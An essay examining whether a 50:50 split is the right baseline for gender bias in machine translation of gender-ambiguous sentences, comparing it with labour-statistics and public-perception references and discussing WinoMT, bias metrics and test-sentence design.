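# Fifty-fifty as the baseline for gender bias in machine translation when the source does not state gender

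## Unstated gender, forced choices and two meanings of random guessing

Gender bias in machine translation is a systematic tilt in how translation software assigns masculine or feminine words to people. The software tends to translate engineers as men and nurses as women, and when the source reveals nothing about a person, it translates them as a man more often than not. Researchers have found this bias in every generation of the technology, from hand-written rules to neural networks, but they need a baseline to measure it. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues point out in their 2021 survey, *Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, that AI research treats bias as a divergence from an ideal or expected value. Anybody who reports a bias has therefore chosen an expected value, whether or not they state it. For sentences that leave a person's gender open, one candidate is an equal split, with masculine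 forms half the time and feminine forms the other half.

### What the target language demands

Savoldi and colleagues sort languages into three groups by how they mark gender. In genderless languages such as Turkish and Finnish, only a few basic words carry gender, mostly kinship terms like "sister" and "brother". Notional gender languages such as English and Danish also have gendered pronouns. In grammatical gender languages such as Spanish and Arabic, every noun belongs to a class, and articles, adjectives and sometimes verbs agree with it. For nouns that refer to people, the class usually matches the person's gender. The Turkish sentence "O iyi bir arkadaş" means that somebody is a good friend. A translator working into English has to choose "he" or "she". A translator working into Spanish has to choose between "él es un buen amigo" and "ella es una buena amiga", which differ in four of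 their five words.

Turkish is one of many languages that do not mark gender in personal pronouns. Of the 378 languages that Siewierska compared for the World Atlas of Language Structures, in *Gender Distinctions in Independent Personal Pronouns*, 254 make no gender distinction in those pronouns. Hungarian is one of them, so "ő egy mérnök" can mean "he is an engineer" or "she is an engineer", and a Hungarian reader finds nothing missing. According to Cho, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Gender Bias in Translation of Gender-neutral Pronouns*, Korean has words for "he" (*ku*) and "she" (*kunye*), but speakers also use *kyay*, an informal word for somebody of their own age or younger, for instance when they do not know the person's gender. Translating *kyay* as "he" or "she" adds a detail that the speaker left out.

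The same problem arises when translating from English. "The doctor" has no gender marking, while Spanish offers *el doctor* and *la doctora*. The linguist Roman Jakobson wrote in 1959, in a passage reproduced on LINGUIST List, that to translate "I hired a worker" accurately, a Russian needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman. He thought languages differ far more in the information speakers must give than in the information they can give.

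Human translators face this problem too. Daphne du Maurier never reveals the gender of the cook in *Rebecca*, and Savoldi and colleagues recount how translators into five grammatical gender languages made the cook either a man or a woman. A neutral output, a translation that marks no gender for the person, sometimes avoids the choice, as "the person is kind" does for the Korean sentence. Often the target language has no neutral form that reads naturally, or the software does not use it, and then the translator or the software has to choose a gender.

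### When a choice can be wrong

A gendered translation can be wrong only if the text indicates the person's gender. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, use three sentences, identical except for the pronoun, in which a mechanic called to inform someone that *he*, *she* or *they* had completed the repair. The first two sentences state the mechanic's gender, so one form of "mechanic" is right and the other is wrong. The third is ambiguous because neither the sentence nor its context indicates the mechanic's gender, and Staliūnaitė and colleagues count both forms as correct translations.

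A single sentence can state one person's gender and leave another's unstated. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) uses the running example "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", in which "her" makes the doctor a woman and leaves the nurse's gender unknown. The biased Spanish translation in the paper has *el doctor* and *la enfermera*. Only the masculine doctor is an error, though a system that made the nurse a woman in all of a thousand such sentences would show a pattern worth investigating.

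The cue to gender doesn't have to be a pronoun. Cho and colleagues gave Google Translate a Korean sentence that used the gender-neutral pronoun *kyay* and said the person was having a period. Google Translate returned "He's on a period," even though the mention of a period indicated the person's gender.

Gender ambiguity is common enough in ordinary use to matter. Johnson (2018), in *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate*, estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries to the service were ambiguous and could take both a feminine and a masculine translation. Some researchers still exclude such sentences from the study of bias. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, define gender bias as a failure to rely on context, so they examine only sentences whose context indicates gender.

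### Masculine default and stereotyping

Two tendencies can make a system's choices lopsided when gender is ambiguous. One is the masculine default, which uses masculine forms whatever the occupation or description, and the other is stereotyping, which uses the form that matches the gender people associate with the job or trait. *ConGA* (2026), a framework for annotating gender in translation, reports tests in which two language models defaulted to masculine forms for people of ambiguous gender and rarely produced feminine ones. *Automatically Identifying Gender Issues in Machine Translation using Perturbations* (Gonen and Webster, 2020) gives an example of stereotyping from an English sentence about whom to ask about pay before flying out for a job. The French translation used the masculine *gestionnaire* for "manager", but when only that word was changed to "secretary", it used the feminine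 *la secrétaire*.

Savoldi and colleagues tie the masculine default and stereotyping to different harms. The default makes women less visible, while stereotyping spreads generalisations about what women and men do. Cho and colleagues concluded in 2019 that stereotyping can also partly hide the masculine default. They ran 2,940 Korean sentences about occupations through three commercial systems. Google Translate chose a feminine pronoun in 6.9% of them and Kakao's translator in 1.5%, but Google used its feminine pronouns for people like fashion designers and hairdressers and kept engineers and professors masculine. Cho and colleagues therefore warned against reading a higher feminine share as a sign of less bias.

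### Fifty per cent as a score and as a share

People use "random guess" and the figure 50% for both kinds of sentence, but the two uses are largely unrelated.

When the source states gender, the 50% baseline is an accuracy. If a test set has equal numbers of men and women, and a translator ignores the gender cues and picks the masculine form with a fixed probability *m*, it gets on average a share *m* of the men and 1 − *m* of the women right. Its expected accuracy is therefore ½*m* + ½(1 − *m*) = ½ for any *m*. A translator that flips a fair coin (*m* = 0.5) has the same expected accuracy as one that always picks the masculine form (*m* = 1).

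An invented test set has 100 English sentences, 50 with "he" and 50 with "she". Half of each group is about jobs that people associate with men, and half is about jobs they associate with women. A second set has the same 100 sentences with the pronouns removed, so that nothing determines the gender. Four imaginary translators would perform as follows on the two sets.

| Translator | "He" sentences right | "She" sentences right | Accuracy | Masculine share without pronouns |
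|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always masculine | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50% | 100% |
| Follows the stereotype of the job | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 50% | 50% |
| Flips a coin | about 25 of 50 | about 25 of 50 | about 50% | about 50% |
| Follows the pronoun, masculine if there is none | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 100% |

Three of the four translators have chance-level accuracy, but only one of them guesses. The other two are perfectly predictable. A score near 50% therefore shows that a translator makes poor use of the cue, but not what it does instead. The same is true of real systems. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, had Llama 2, an older general-purpose language model, translate sentences with stated gender into Italian. Its overall accuracy was 48.9%, close to that of coin-flipping, but it was right 80.8% of the time for men and 23.3% for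 women.

When the source is genuinely ambiguous, accuracy doesn't apply because neither form can be wrong. We can only measure the shares of masculine and feminine forms, and 50% is the share expected of each if chance alone decided between them. The coin-flipper, who did badly when there was a pronoun to follow, now matches the equal split, while the translator in the bottom row, despite perfect accuracy where gender is stated, is almost as far from it as possible.

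A single masculine translation of "doctor" can't show whether a system chooses evenly between genders, so a tester has to look across many sentences, query the same system repeatedly, or read the probabilities inside the model. Staliūnaitė and colleagues use the model's probabilities to illustrate the ideal. In a sentence about a protester whom the text later calls "she", an unbiased model should strongly prefer the Spanish feminine article *la*. If the text uses "they" instead, the model should give *la* and *el* equal probability. An even share across many sentences can hide bias, since the stereotype-follower in the table achieves one by making every mechanic a man and every librarian a woman.

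### WinoMT and the 2019 scores

Much of the confusion between the two meanings goes back to WinoMT, a test set that Stanovsky and colleagues built in 2019 by joining two existing collections of English sentences. Each sentence has two people, named by their roles, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. Of the 3,888 sentences, 1,826 have a masculine pronoun, 1,822 a feminine one and 240 a neutral "they". The set is also balanced between sentences where the pronoun's gender fits the stereotype for the role and sentences where it defies it, based on US labour statistics. To score a translation, one program finds the word for the person the pronoun refers to, and another identifies its grammatical gender, which is checked against the English pronoun. Native speakers who checked a sample agreed with the programs 87% of the time.

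Stanovsky and colleagues tested six systems on eight target languages and found that the best system for a language often "does not do much better than a random guess". The top commercial scores were 59.4% into Spanish, 42.4% into Italian and 39.7% into Russian, though German reached 74.1%. Those figures are now out of date. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models tuned for translation follow stated gender much better than the general models they derive from, but keep a strong masculine default when there is no cue.

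The remark about guessing was about accuracy on sentences that state gender, and it only compared the systems' scores with that of random guessing. The systems were not choosing genders at random. A translator that always wrote masculine forms would get 1,826 of 3,888 sentences right, or 47%, if the 240 neutral sentences count as misses. SYSTRAN's system scored 45.6% into Spanish, and did far better on men than on women.

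The neutral sentences can also distort WinoMT's main measure of bias, which is the gap between a masculine and a feminine score. Choubey, Currey and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Improving Gender Translation Accuracy with Filtered Self-Training* with two hypothetical systems that are equally accurate on "he" and on "she" sentences. System A makes every neutral person masculine, and system B makes half of them masculine and half feminine. Each score drops when a system uses that gender where the answer key does not, so all of A's neutral sentences lower its masculine score. Its gap turns negative, as if it favoured women. Choubey and colleagues argue that A may well be the one biased towards men, and they proposed a measure that leaves out the neutral sentences. Another remedy is to take those sentences out of the accuracy test and separately study the distribution of genders in their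 translations.

### Where the equal split came from

That second idea grew out of work on pronouns. For *Assessing Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018) put 1,019 job titles into simple sentences like "ő egy mérnök" in 12 languages and had Google Translate turn them into English in April 2018. On average, 58.9% of the results had a male pronoun, 11.8% a female one and 15.9% a neutral one; in the rest, they could not identify a pronoun. Counting only "he" and "she", the masculine share was about 83%. They tested whether male pronouns significantly outnumbered female ones, which makes equality the dividing line. But they wrote that a fair system's shares could depart from 50:50, so long as they did not misrepresent who actually holds the jobs.

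By December of that year, Google had changed the product. Johnson reported that it now gave both a feminine and a masculine translation of the Turkish "o bir doktor", which it had previously translated only as "he is a doctor".

In 2019, Cho and colleagues wrote 4,236 short Korean sentences with almost nothing in them to indicate a man or a woman. They explicitly proposed that translations of such a set contain each gender "as equally as possible", or use neutral pronouns where the language has them, because a translator with no context should avoid "a hasty guess". They preferred neutral translations, and their scoring formula rewards these above an even split. They did not claim that training text should be half about men and half about women, or that a system is a biased translator just because its test output leans toward one gender. They added that a system must also be able to tell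 these sentences from the ones whose gender it has to get right.

Two years later, Savoldi and colleagues discussed both experiments and wrote more directly that the choice between "he" and "she" "should be random", because the sentences are ambiguous by design. Cho and colleagues had come close to saying this, but Prates and colleagues had explicitly allowed for a system whose pronouns follow the gender make-up of the workforce.

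## Choosing the reference: an equal split, labour statistics or public perception

A reference distribution is the shares of masculine and feminine forms with which a tester compares a system's choices. Prates and colleagues were choosing one when they allowed for a system whose pronouns follow the workforce. The choice of reference can reverse the result. Suppose a system translates 100 ambiguous sentences about nurses and uses feminine forms in 80. That is 30 percentage points too many compared with an equal split, but 10 points too few if the reference is the workforce in a country where 90% of nurses are women.

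Besides the equal split, researchers have used labour statistics, which give the shares of men and women working in each occupation, and public perception, measured by asking people which jobs they think of as men's or women's. Talat and Blodgett (2025), in *Ethics and Bias in Natural Language Processing*, call bias and fairness "essentially contested concepts", with several definitions that sometimes conflict, so nobody should expect a proof that one reference is right. Some arguments for a reference can still be better than others, and some common arguments for the equal split are weaker than they seem.

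### Both translations are correct

The simplest argument for an equal split is that the masculine and feminine translations are equally correct, so a system should use them equally often. The premise is mostly sound. Deery and Bailey (2022), in *The Bias Dilemma*, a philosophy paper about bias in language software, write that there is no wrong answer when translating "O bir doktor" on its own. Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, a later version of their 2025 paper, hired professionals to translate 100 WinoMT sentences into French, Spanish, Ukrainian and Russian, once with a woman and once with a man. Both versions counted as correct where the English pronoun was "they".

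The masculine and feminine forms of a word are not always interchangeable. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Russian speakers use the masculine *vrach* even for a doctor they know to be a woman, because the feminine *vrachikha* is considered rude. A tester who expected an equal split here would be expecting the rude form in half of the translations.

Even when a masculine and a feminine translation are both correct, it doesn't follow that each should appear half the time. The French word *canapé* can be "sofa" or "couch" in English, and a translator who always writes "sofa" has made no mistake. In the same way, a thousand translations can make every doctor a man without any one of them being wrong. Menis Mastromichalakis, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) accept this in *Assumed Identities*, which tests translations of ambiguous job titles, and look for bias only in the pattern across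 many translations. But correctness gives no reason for that pattern to be even, because every possible pattern is made up of correct translations.

The argument does establish that the source text doesn't justify skewed translations. If a system makes 95% of doctors men when the source does not state their gender, the explanation must lie outside the source text.

### The principle of indifference

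Another argument for an equal split is that the source gives no reason to think the person is a man rather than a woman, so a translator should treat the two as equally likely. This applies the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when no relevant evidence favours one over another. The rule goes back to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that we find a probability by counting cases about which we are "equally undecided", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probability and Induction* recounts.

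Staliūnaitė and colleagues reach a similar position by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. More data or a better model can remove some uncertainty, but not the kind that comes from ambiguity in the sentence itself. They argue that a good model should stay uncertain about an ambiguous sentence, since preferring one reading means drawing on a bias.

The principle of indifference has a poor reputation among philosophers. *On the Principle of Indifference* (2012), which defends it, lists the main objections as circularity, limited applicability, inconsistency and dependence on unjustified empirical assumptions. Not all of these objections matter for translation.

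The charge of circularity is harmless here because it concerns Laplace's definition of probability, and a person testing a translation system isn't trying to define probability. Laplace defined it by counting equally possible cases, so if "equally possible" just means "equally probable", he assumed the thing he was defining. The Soviet mathematician Boris Gnedenko avoided the problem by treating equal probability as a basic notion that needs no definition. The charge of limited applicability is also harmless here, at least in the forms that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. Laplace's method fails for an infinite list of cases and can't produce probabilities that aren't ratios of whole numbers, but neither problem arises with two grammatical forms.

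An equal split can give inconsistent answers because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided. Someone who knows nothing about a die could give each of its six faces a probability of one sixth, or could divide the outcomes into "six" and "not six" and give each a half. The same problem arises in translation. French has *auteur* for a male author and both *auteure* and *autrice* for a female author, so the masculine gets a half if we count genders but a third if we count words. If a neutral translation is also available, an equal split between masculine, feminine and neutral gives each a third, so masculine and feminine stay equal but neither is at 50%.

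Dividing by gender is sensible for a tester who wants to know about gender, but that division is the tester's choice and doesn't follow from the principle. Cho and colleagues designed their score to favour neutral translations, and an even split between "he" and "she" scores highest only when the share of neutral translations is held fixed. An even split with no neutral translations scores 0.5, while a fully neutral output scores 1.

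The objection about empirical assumptions is the most serious. If I have never seen a particular coin, I may give heads a probability of one half, but I haven't discovered that it lands heads half the time. Likewise, a sentence that leaves out a doctor's gender is no evidence that half of all doctors are women. The principle of indifference also applies only when relevant evidence is missing, and here it often isn't. In the Hungarian sentence "ő egy bányász" ("he/she is a miner"), the grammar gives no clue to gender, but the word "miner" does, because the translator probably knows that most miners are men. To reach an equal split, the translator would have to ignore that knowledge, and the principle gives no reason to do so.

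Even if the doctor is equally likely to be a man or a woman, it doesn't follow that a system should use "he" and "she" equally often. Always writing "he" would be as accurate as flipping a coin, just as it is on a balanced test set. If accuracy is all that matters, equal probabilities give no reason to prefer the coin flip to a complete masculine default.

The gap is narrower when a tester reads a model's internal probabilities, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues do, because equal probabilities for *la* and *el* look much more like the even-handed uncertainty that the principle recommends. But their formal condition for an unbiased model does not require an equal split, only that the model be more uncertain when gender is ambiguous than when the source states it.

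### Equal representation as a norm

The remaining argument for an equal split is that it is fair. This is a moral argument, best kept separate from the evidential one. Deery and Bailey distinguish descriptive accuracy, which is representing the world as it is, from normative correctness, which is matching the world as it ought to be. We want a camera to be descriptively accurate, since one that blurred out immoral acts would be useless to police investigating a robbery. We hold people to a different standard, and don't excuse a sexist remark just because it accurately reflects how the speaker's neighbours talk.

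Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues apply this distinction to translation, calling its two sides "predictive accuracy" and "normative correctness". They measure predictive accuracy against labour statistics and normative correctness against an equal split. But when Deery and Bailey discuss language models, descriptive accuracy mostly means accuracy about how people *use words*. If people write "she" near "nurse" more often than "he", a model that does the same is descriptively accurate, regardless of how many nurses are women. Deery and Bailey give the example of a Turkish text about John's brother, a nurse, which Google Translate rendered with "She is a nurse". They call this a mistranslation and a biased output, but still descriptively accurate about usage. "Accuracy" could therefore mean fidelity to the text, to usage or to the workforce, and a system can do well on one and badly on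 another.

One can accept the statistics and still make the moral argument. Deery and Bailey quote the philosopher Rima Basu, who imagines a place where a history of discrimination has made skin colour a very good indicator that somebody is a member of staff. Assuming that somebody is staff because of their skin colour may be well supported by the evidence and still be morally wrong. One could say the same of a translation system that assumes every surgeon is a man, even in a country where nearly all surgeons are. Scale makes the problem worse because, as Deery and Bailey point out, a model picks up a bias from one group of writers and passes it on to a much larger group of readers, who are then more likely to repeat it, perhaps in text that trains the next model.

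They also see a cost in correcting for bias, which is that it can hide useful information. Their example, taken from two other researchers, is an image search for "CEO". In 2018, women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, and Google changed its results to show a higher proportion of women. Somebody who wants evidence of the disparity would then have a harder time finding it in the pictures. (Deery and Bailey doubt that search results were an accurate record to begin with.)

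I don't think this cost carries over to ambiguous translations, or at least not much of it.

 

A reader who meets one doctor in a translated sentence isn't trying to find out how many doctors are women, and the translation can't hide that information because the source never contained it. Deery and Bailey see little room for imposing norms on translation in general, since a sexist sentence has to stay sexist in the other language. But when the source leaves gender ambiguous, the masculine and feminine versions are equally faithful, so a system can follow a norm without becoming less accurate. The fairness argument therefore faces fewer objections here than in most other uses of language software.

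Using an equal split still requires a reason for treating equality as the right norm. Deery and Bailey say that normative correctness always depends on some conception of how the world should be, and there are several such conceptions. A translator could avoid gender wherever possible, match the proportions of women and men in the workforce, or use feminine forms more than half the time to make up for past imbalance.

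The best argument for an equal split is symmetry. A standard that treats men and women alike should not change when "man" and "woman" are swapped. The swap turns a standard of 70% masculine forms into one of 70% feminine forms, and only a 50% standard stays the same. It has to apply within each occupation, because stereotyped translations can also split evenly overall.

Applied that strictly, the norm would make half of all midwives in ambiguous sentences men, although few midwives are men. A supporter of the equal split has to accept this, but can reply that the standard concerns what the software adds to a text that left gender open and doesn't describe actual midwives.

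### The objection from the workforce

Farkas and Németh (2020), in *How to Measure Gender Bias in Machine Translation*, raise the main objection to a 50:50 baseline. If most people in a job are men, a system that usually writes "he" for that job may only be reflecting the workforce. A tester who compares its output with an equal split would then mistake the makeup of the workforce for a fault in the software. They wanted a measure that would also be fair to the system.

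One study put 742 Hungarian occupation names into sentences with the gender-neutral Hungarian pronoun and translated them into English with Google Translate in April 2020. It then compared the English pronouns with three references: the shares of men and women in each occupation in Hungary, the same shares in the United States, and a Hungarian survey on whether people generally perceive certain jobs as feminine or masculine. The survey comparison covered 100 jobs.

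Google Translate gave one pronoun per sentence, so it couldn't reproduce a 60:40 workforce even in principle. Farkas and Németh therefore compared it with an "optimal deterministic translator", an imaginary system that also gives the same answer every time, but always picks the gender of the majority. Their measure of bias is

B = (Et − Eo) / Eo

where Et is the expected error of the system under test and Eo is the expected error of the optimal translator.

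In a job where 60% of workers are women, the optimal translator always writes "she" and is wrong about the 40% who are men, so Eo = 0.4. If the tested system also always writes "she", its error is the same and B = 0. If it always writes "he", it is wrong about the 60% who are women, so Et = 0.6 and B = (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.4 = 0.5, which means it makes 50% more errors than the optimal translator.

A translation was counted as wrong if the optimal translator would have chosen the other pronoun. By this measure, 35% of the translations were wrong according to the Hungarian workforce data and 44% according to the American data. Many more of the errors went against women than against men. Among the 100 surveyed jobs, 20% of the translations were wrong by public perception and 30% by workforce figures, so Google's pronouns matched public perception more closely than they matched the actual workforce.

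That last result weakens the excuse that the software reflects the workforce. Taken alone, it is modest evidence, because it comes from one system in 2020 and the gap is ten jobs in a hundred, but Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues found a slight tendency in the same direction across six systems in 2025. The result also shows that comparing a system's choices with public perception can help show where those choices come from. A match is not a sign of fairness, because a system that matched public perception perfectly would reproduce the public's stereotypes.

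The share of translations counted as wrong rose by nine percentage points when Farkas and Németh switched from one country's workforce statistics to another's, even though the translations were the same.

### What happens to B at the extremes

An equal split does not work as the reference in this formula. If the reference is 50:50, "he" and "she" are each wrong half the time, so Et and Eo are both 0.5 and B is 0 whatever the system does. Even a system that translated all 742 occupations as male would get a perfect score. This happens because the formula measures avoidable errors, and when the two genders are equally likely, neither pronoun is less likely to be wrong.

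At the other extreme, if the larger gender has a share *p* of the job and the system picks the other pronoun, then Et = *p*, Eo = 1 − *p*, and B = (2*p* − 1) / (1 − *p*). B therefore grows without limit as the job approaches a single gender.

| Share of the larger gender | Error of the optimal translator | Error with the other pronoun | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.5 |
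| 70% | 30% | 70% | 1.33 |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 8 |
| 99% | 1% | 99% | 98 |
| 100% | 0% | 100% | undefined |

With the Hungarian data, B for the wrong translations ranged from 0.001 to 173.44. The highest value corresponds to a job in which one gender makes up about 0.6% of the workers. Doubling that share would roughly halve B, though the translation would be hardly any less wrong. An average of B across occupations would therefore depend mostly on a few very segregated jobs, and on how precisely the few men or women in them were counted.

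A more basic problem is that B treats the majority rule as free of bias. In a job that is 60% women, the optimal translator makes 100% of the workers women. This exaggerates the imbalance in the workforce and removes every male nurse and female engineer from ambiguous sentences. Farkas and Németh seem to have had doubts about the label. Their 2022 journal version changes "optimal" to "real-world oriented", which better describes a system that guesses well from statistics.

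Their objection works against anyone who reads every departure from 50:50 as a sign of prejudice, but it doesn't show that measuring the departure is a mistake. A tester can find that a system translates 90% of mechanics as men, and then ask separately how much of this the gender makeup of the workforce could explain.

### The most accurate guesser

An equal split can conflict with accuracy. Suppose a job has 100 workers, 70 men and 30 women, and a system has to translate one sentence about each of them that does not state the worker's gender. The system could always write "he", write "he" at random in 70% of the sentences to match the workforce, or choose between "he" and "she" by coin flip.

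| Strategy | Men right | Women right | Accuracy | Distance from an equal split | Distance from the workforce share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "he" | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 50 points | 30 points |
| "He" in 70% of sentences | 49 of 70 | 9 of 30 | 58% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Coin flip | 35 of 70 | 15 of 30 | 50% | 0 points | 20 points |

The 58% is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, because the system is right when it writes "he" for a man or "she" for a woman. A system that writes "he" with probability *m* has an expected accuracy of 0.7*m* + 0.3(1 − *m*), or 0.3 + 0.4*m*. This rises with *m*, so always writing "he" is the most accurate strategy. Judging the three systems against an equal split therefore ranks them in reverse order of accuracy, with the coin-flipper looking ideal and the system that always writes "he" looking the most biased.

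This is a serious objection to having deployed software choose gender at random. Among 1,000 people with this job, a random choice would give the wrong gender to 500, while always choosing the majority gender would give it to 300. Most of the people affected would presumably rather have the right pronoun than a balanced distribution of pronouns.

But the table gives labour statistics only qualified support. Always writing "he" is also the strategy furthest from the workforce share, further even than the coin. For a job with a male majority, this is true whenever men hold less than 75% of it. Someone who wants the most accurate guesses therefore needs a different system from someone who wants translations to mirror the workforce, though both would say they rely on labour statistics. Farkas and Németh's optimal translator fits the first goal, while Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues compare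 systems with the workforce shares themselves.

The majority rule also puts all of its mistakes on one group, here women. As with stated gender, a guesser gets a share *m* of men and 1 − *m* of women right, whether the workforce is 70% men or 99% women. These shares are equal only when *m* is one half, so among systems that have to guess, only an even guesser misgenders men and women at the same rate. This argument for the equal split is compatible with the labour statistics and doesn't depend on the principle of indifference. Whether equal rates are worth losing 20 points of accuracy is a moral question that can't be settled with labour statistics.

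A wrong pronoun does less harm in a test than in ordinary use, because the doctors and mechanics in test sentences are usually invented. A tester can use the equal split to measure a system's gender bias without recommending that the finished product choose genders at random.

### Which workforce, and which person

Using labour statistics as the reference also means choosing which population to count. For translation from Hungarian into English, the Hungarian workforce is a reasonable guide to the people mentioned in a Hungarian local newspaper. American figures may be closer to what some English-speaking readers expect, but English also has readers in many other countries. Farkas and Németh used both Hungarian and American figures. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, translating from English into French and Greek, calculated shares for France and Greece from a European labour survey covering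 2011 to 2023. They acknowledged that people speak both languages elsewhere and offered the two countries as examples.

The people who matter most are surely those the text is about, and they may live in neither country. A Hungarian magazine can run an article about surgeons in Japan, and a novel can be set in a hospital in 1950. Even within the right country and decade, the people mentioned in texts aren't a random sample of the workforce. A newspaper that mostly quotes senior doctors is writing about a different group from the one in the labour survey. A perfect labour-share reference would need the gender make-up of the people mentioned in ambiguous sentences, and it's hard to see how anyone could collect that when the writers left out their gender.

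Labour statistics also have more ordinary gaps. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues had the shares of men and women only for fairly broad groups of occupations. At that level, the international classification they used puts nurses and midwives in the same group, so both jobs get the same expected share. Newer jobs such as content creator may not fit the classification well. Official statistics generally count only men and women, so they give no expected share for neutral translations. They also don't cover friends, neighbours and protesters, because these aren't occupations. The equal split has practical advantages, though they don't make it fairer. It needs no data, applies to any word for a person, and doesn't change with the labour market, which makes it easier to compare systems across languages and years.

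The usual objection to labour statistics is that a base rate, the share of a group that has some characteristic, doesn't tell us about a particular member of the group. Even if 70% of engineers are men, the engineer in the sentence either is a man or isn't. Richard von Mises's theory of probability supports this objection. He defined probability as a frequency in a long series of similar events, and held that a question about a single case, such as whether Germany will one day be at war with Liberia, has no probability as an answer. On this view, the 70% describes engineers as a group and doesn't give the probability that the engineer in the sentence is a man.

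Taken literally, the reply defeats the argument from indifference as well as the argument from labour statistics, because if no probability applies to this engineer, one half doesn't apply either. Other theories do allow probabilities for single cases. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, subjectivists treat probability as a degree of belief, which a person can have about a single case. Someone who had to bet on the engineer's gender could expect to lose money by ignoring the 70%.

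The reply is more convincing as a point about what a translator is entitled to write. A bet is openly a guess, but "he is an engineer" appears in the translation as though the author had said it, and the reader can't tell that the software chose "he" from a statistic. That is a good reason to prefer a neutral form or show both translations, and some researchers would go further and leave ambiguous sentences out of bias tests altogether. A coin flip would still be no better informed about the engineer, because "she" would be just as much an invention.

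## Writing test sentences whose gender cannot be known

An equal split is a fair baseline only when the source does not reveal the person's gender. The risk for a tester is writing a sentence that reveals it by accident.

If 20 of 100 test sentences leak the person's gender, all pointing to a woman, a system that follows every leak and splits the other 80 evenly produces 60 feminine forms and 40 masculine ones, so it seems to favour women. Leaks that balance can make a biased system look fairer than it is. If ten point to a man and ten to a woman, a system that makes 90% of the ambiguous people men produces 72 + 10 = 82 masculine forms. Its skew, the distance of its masculine share from one half, appears to be 32 points when it is really 40. If a share *q* of the sentences leak equally in both directions, a system that follows them shows only 1 − *q* of its real skew.

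The word "miner" is evidence of gender, but it has to stay because the tester wants to know how the system responds to the job title. The rest of the sentence should add as little evidence as possible. Hackenbuchner, Tezcan and Daems (2025), in *What Triggers my Model?*, give the example "The patient went into labour", which has no pronoun but makes the patient very likely a woman.

Weaker hints are harder to remove. Hackenbuchner and her colleagues worked with 60 English sentences from real texts. For each sentence, 20 people had marked any words that affected their idea of the person's gender, and their agreement was only "fair" (0.364 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The study also traced which English words pushed a translation model towards a masculine or feminine form in German. In a sentence about a scotch maker and a consumer who might throw the bottle away, "scotch"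 influenced the consumer's gender in the translation more than any other context word, even though it does not indicate gender. A sentence can be ambiguous on any sensible reading and still contain words that influence the system, so a tester also has to keep those words constant or vary them on purpose.

### Templates

A template is a fixed sentence with a gap for the job, such as "S/he is a [job]" in Korean or "ő egy [job]" in Hungarian. Only the job changes, so any difference between the translations of two jobs must come from the job titles.

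A job title can itself suggest the person's gender. Farkas and Németh left out *védőnő*, a female health worker, because the ending *-nő* means "woman". They also left out actors, since Hungarian has *színésznő* for an actress and speakers use the general word *színész* somewhat more often for men. They excluded religious jobs because many are tied to one gender.

The choice of jobs also affects the overall share of masculine forms, so that share means little without the list of jobs. A system that always follows stereotypes produces 50% masculine forms on a balanced list, but 80% on a list with four "men's" jobs for every "women's" job.

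The wording of a template can affect the result. A Hungarian can write "ő egy orvos" ("he/she is a doctor"), start it with a capital letter, or drop the article and write "ő orvos". Farkas and Németh found that these small changes could alter the pronoun Google Translate produced in 2020. They used the lower-case version with the article because Prates and colleagues had used it. That makes the two studies easier to compare, but it doesn't show that this version produces the system's usual pronoun. Capitalization gives no information about a doctor's gender, so a tester who tries only one wording may mistake an effect of the wording for an effect of the job. To guard against this, testers can put each job into several equivalent wordings and count all the results.

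Adjectives can also change the outcome. Farkas and Németh added "good", "very good", "bad" and "very bad" to their sentences and found that the job mattered more than the adjective. *GENDEROUS* (Hackenbuchner, Gkovedarou and Daems, 2025) tests adjectives more systematically. It starts with 30 English sentences such as "The assistant finished the work". Ten of the jobs are held mostly by women in the United States, ten mostly by men, and ten by a mixture. Another 450 sentences combine each job with 15 adjectives, five associated with women, five with men and five with neither.

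For jobs held mostly by women, "shy" and "pleasant" made a masculine translation less likely. If a test set described only nurses as "shy", a tester could not separate the effect of "nurse" from that of "shy". Pairing every adjective with every job solves this, but filling gaps mechanically can produce phrases that a system mistranslates. One system translated the "stable" nutritionist as a nutritionist who works in a stable.

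The main weakness of templates is that people rarely write such sentences. A result for "ő egy orvos" may not hold for a mention of a doctor in a news report. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues make this criticism of the study by Prates and colleagues.

### Replacing "he" and "she" with "they"

Another method starts from sentences that state gender and removes the cue. Manna and colleagues did this to WinoMT by replacing its gendered pronouns with "they" or "them" and adjusting the verbs to match. "The developer visited the hairdresser because he needed to cut his hair" became "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." They use the new set to measure what they call Prior Bias, the shares of masculine and feminine forms a model produces when the source gives no gender cue.

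Changing "he" or "she" to "they" in a WinoMT sentence is useful because each ambiguous sentence then has a twin with stated gender. A tester can compare how a system translates the same sentence with each pronoun. Two sentences that differ only in "he" and "she" become identical once both say "they", so they should count as one piece of evidence.

Mentioning a second person in the sentence can skew the result. The sentence doesn't state the gender of the developer or the hairdresser, so it stays ambiguous whichever of them "they" refers to. But a system that has just translated the hairdresser as female may be more likely to translate the developer as male, and the tester would then be measuring the effect of the pairing rather than of the job. Sentences about one person avoid this problem.

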